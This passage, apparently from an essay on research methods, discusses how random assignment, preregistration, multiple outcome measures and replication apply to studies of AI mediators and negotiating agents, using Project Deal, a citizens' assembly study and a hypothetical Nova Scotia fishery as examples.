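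How much this matters depends on the claim. The 56 percent preference for the machine's statements applies to one system in one period, and a newer model might do much better. The finding that people prefer statements that take their criticisms into account should last longer, because it depends more on people than on the model. Researchers can also keep the procedure and the participants' original opinions, and ask new people to compare statements by old and new models. They can't do this as easily in a long negotiation, where each proposal affects what people say next.

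### Remedies from social science

Social scientists have faced most of these problems for decades. Their best tool for finding causes is random assignment. If researchers assign AI mediators at random, the people with and without one should be similar on average in every other way, including ways nobody has thought of.

Random assignment works less well when participants affect each other. In Project Deal, much of what people with Opus gained was money their colleagues lost. If everyone had switched from Haiku to Opus, sellers would have pushed the price up by $2.68 and buyers would have pushed it down by $2.45, a net increase of $0.23. Random assignment within a market shows who gains an advantage, but not whether the market as a whole is better off. To find that out, researchers have to assign whole markets at random, and Anthropic had only four.

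A study of a fishery would have the same problem on a larger scale. Even if all 35 Indigenous communities with the treaty right agreed to take part, a comparison of two mediators could assign only 17 or 18 communities to each. The communities also negotiate with the same federal government, so an agreement with one could change what people in another expect.

Another remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses, measures and planned analysis before they collect data. It is meant to counter practices that Hillygus (2018) describes, such as analysing many subgroups and reporting the ones that show an effect, or leaving studies that find nothing unpublished. The citizens' assembly, for example, covered nine questions. If deliberation had no effect and the questions were independent, there would still be a 1 − 0.95⁹ = 37 percent chance of at least one result significant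 at the usual 5 percent level. Tessler and colleagues found some evidence of a shift on five questions, far more than chance would normally produce, but they properly called this analysis exploratory.

Preregistration can't make a poor measure better. It is also hardest to use where the problem is least well specified. Suppose researchers in Nova Scotia announce that they will count agreements about fishing seasons, and after three months the parties decide that the real issue is who issues the licences. The researchers can either keep a measure that no longer matters or change it after seeing some of the results. A reasonable compromise is to register a process for changing measures, such as having a panel from all sides decide before it sees how the mediator is doing.

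Using several outcome measures also helps. In Project Deal, researchers would have missed either the worse prices or how satisfied people were if they had used only one measure. But each added measure raises the chance of a false positive unless researchers adjust for it. Also, none of the measures in these studies covers people outside the group, such as a fisher whom nobody invited.

The last remedy is to repeat a study at new sites, which can show whether the direction and size of an effect hold elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a study of retail price negotiations in which buyers with weaker agents paid around 2 percent more. In Project Deal, Haiku's disadvantage as a buyer was about 12 percent of the average price. Weaker agents did worse in both settings, but a prediction of the size of the effect in one study based on the other would have been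 far off.

A repeated study is harder to interpret when its result differs. Bryan et al. (2019), in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, warn that people who repeat a study also make choices that can affect the result, and that preregistration doesn't adequately solve this. *Language, agency, and deliberation*, which proposes ways to analyse citizens' discussions by computer, also cautions that the same score may mean different things in Santiago and Oslo. If an AI mediator helped in a Nova Scotia harbour and failed in a Norwegian one, the cause could be the mediator, the translation, the fishing laws or the people who turned up. Researchers would need many harbours to tell these causes apart, and would have to persuade each one to take part.
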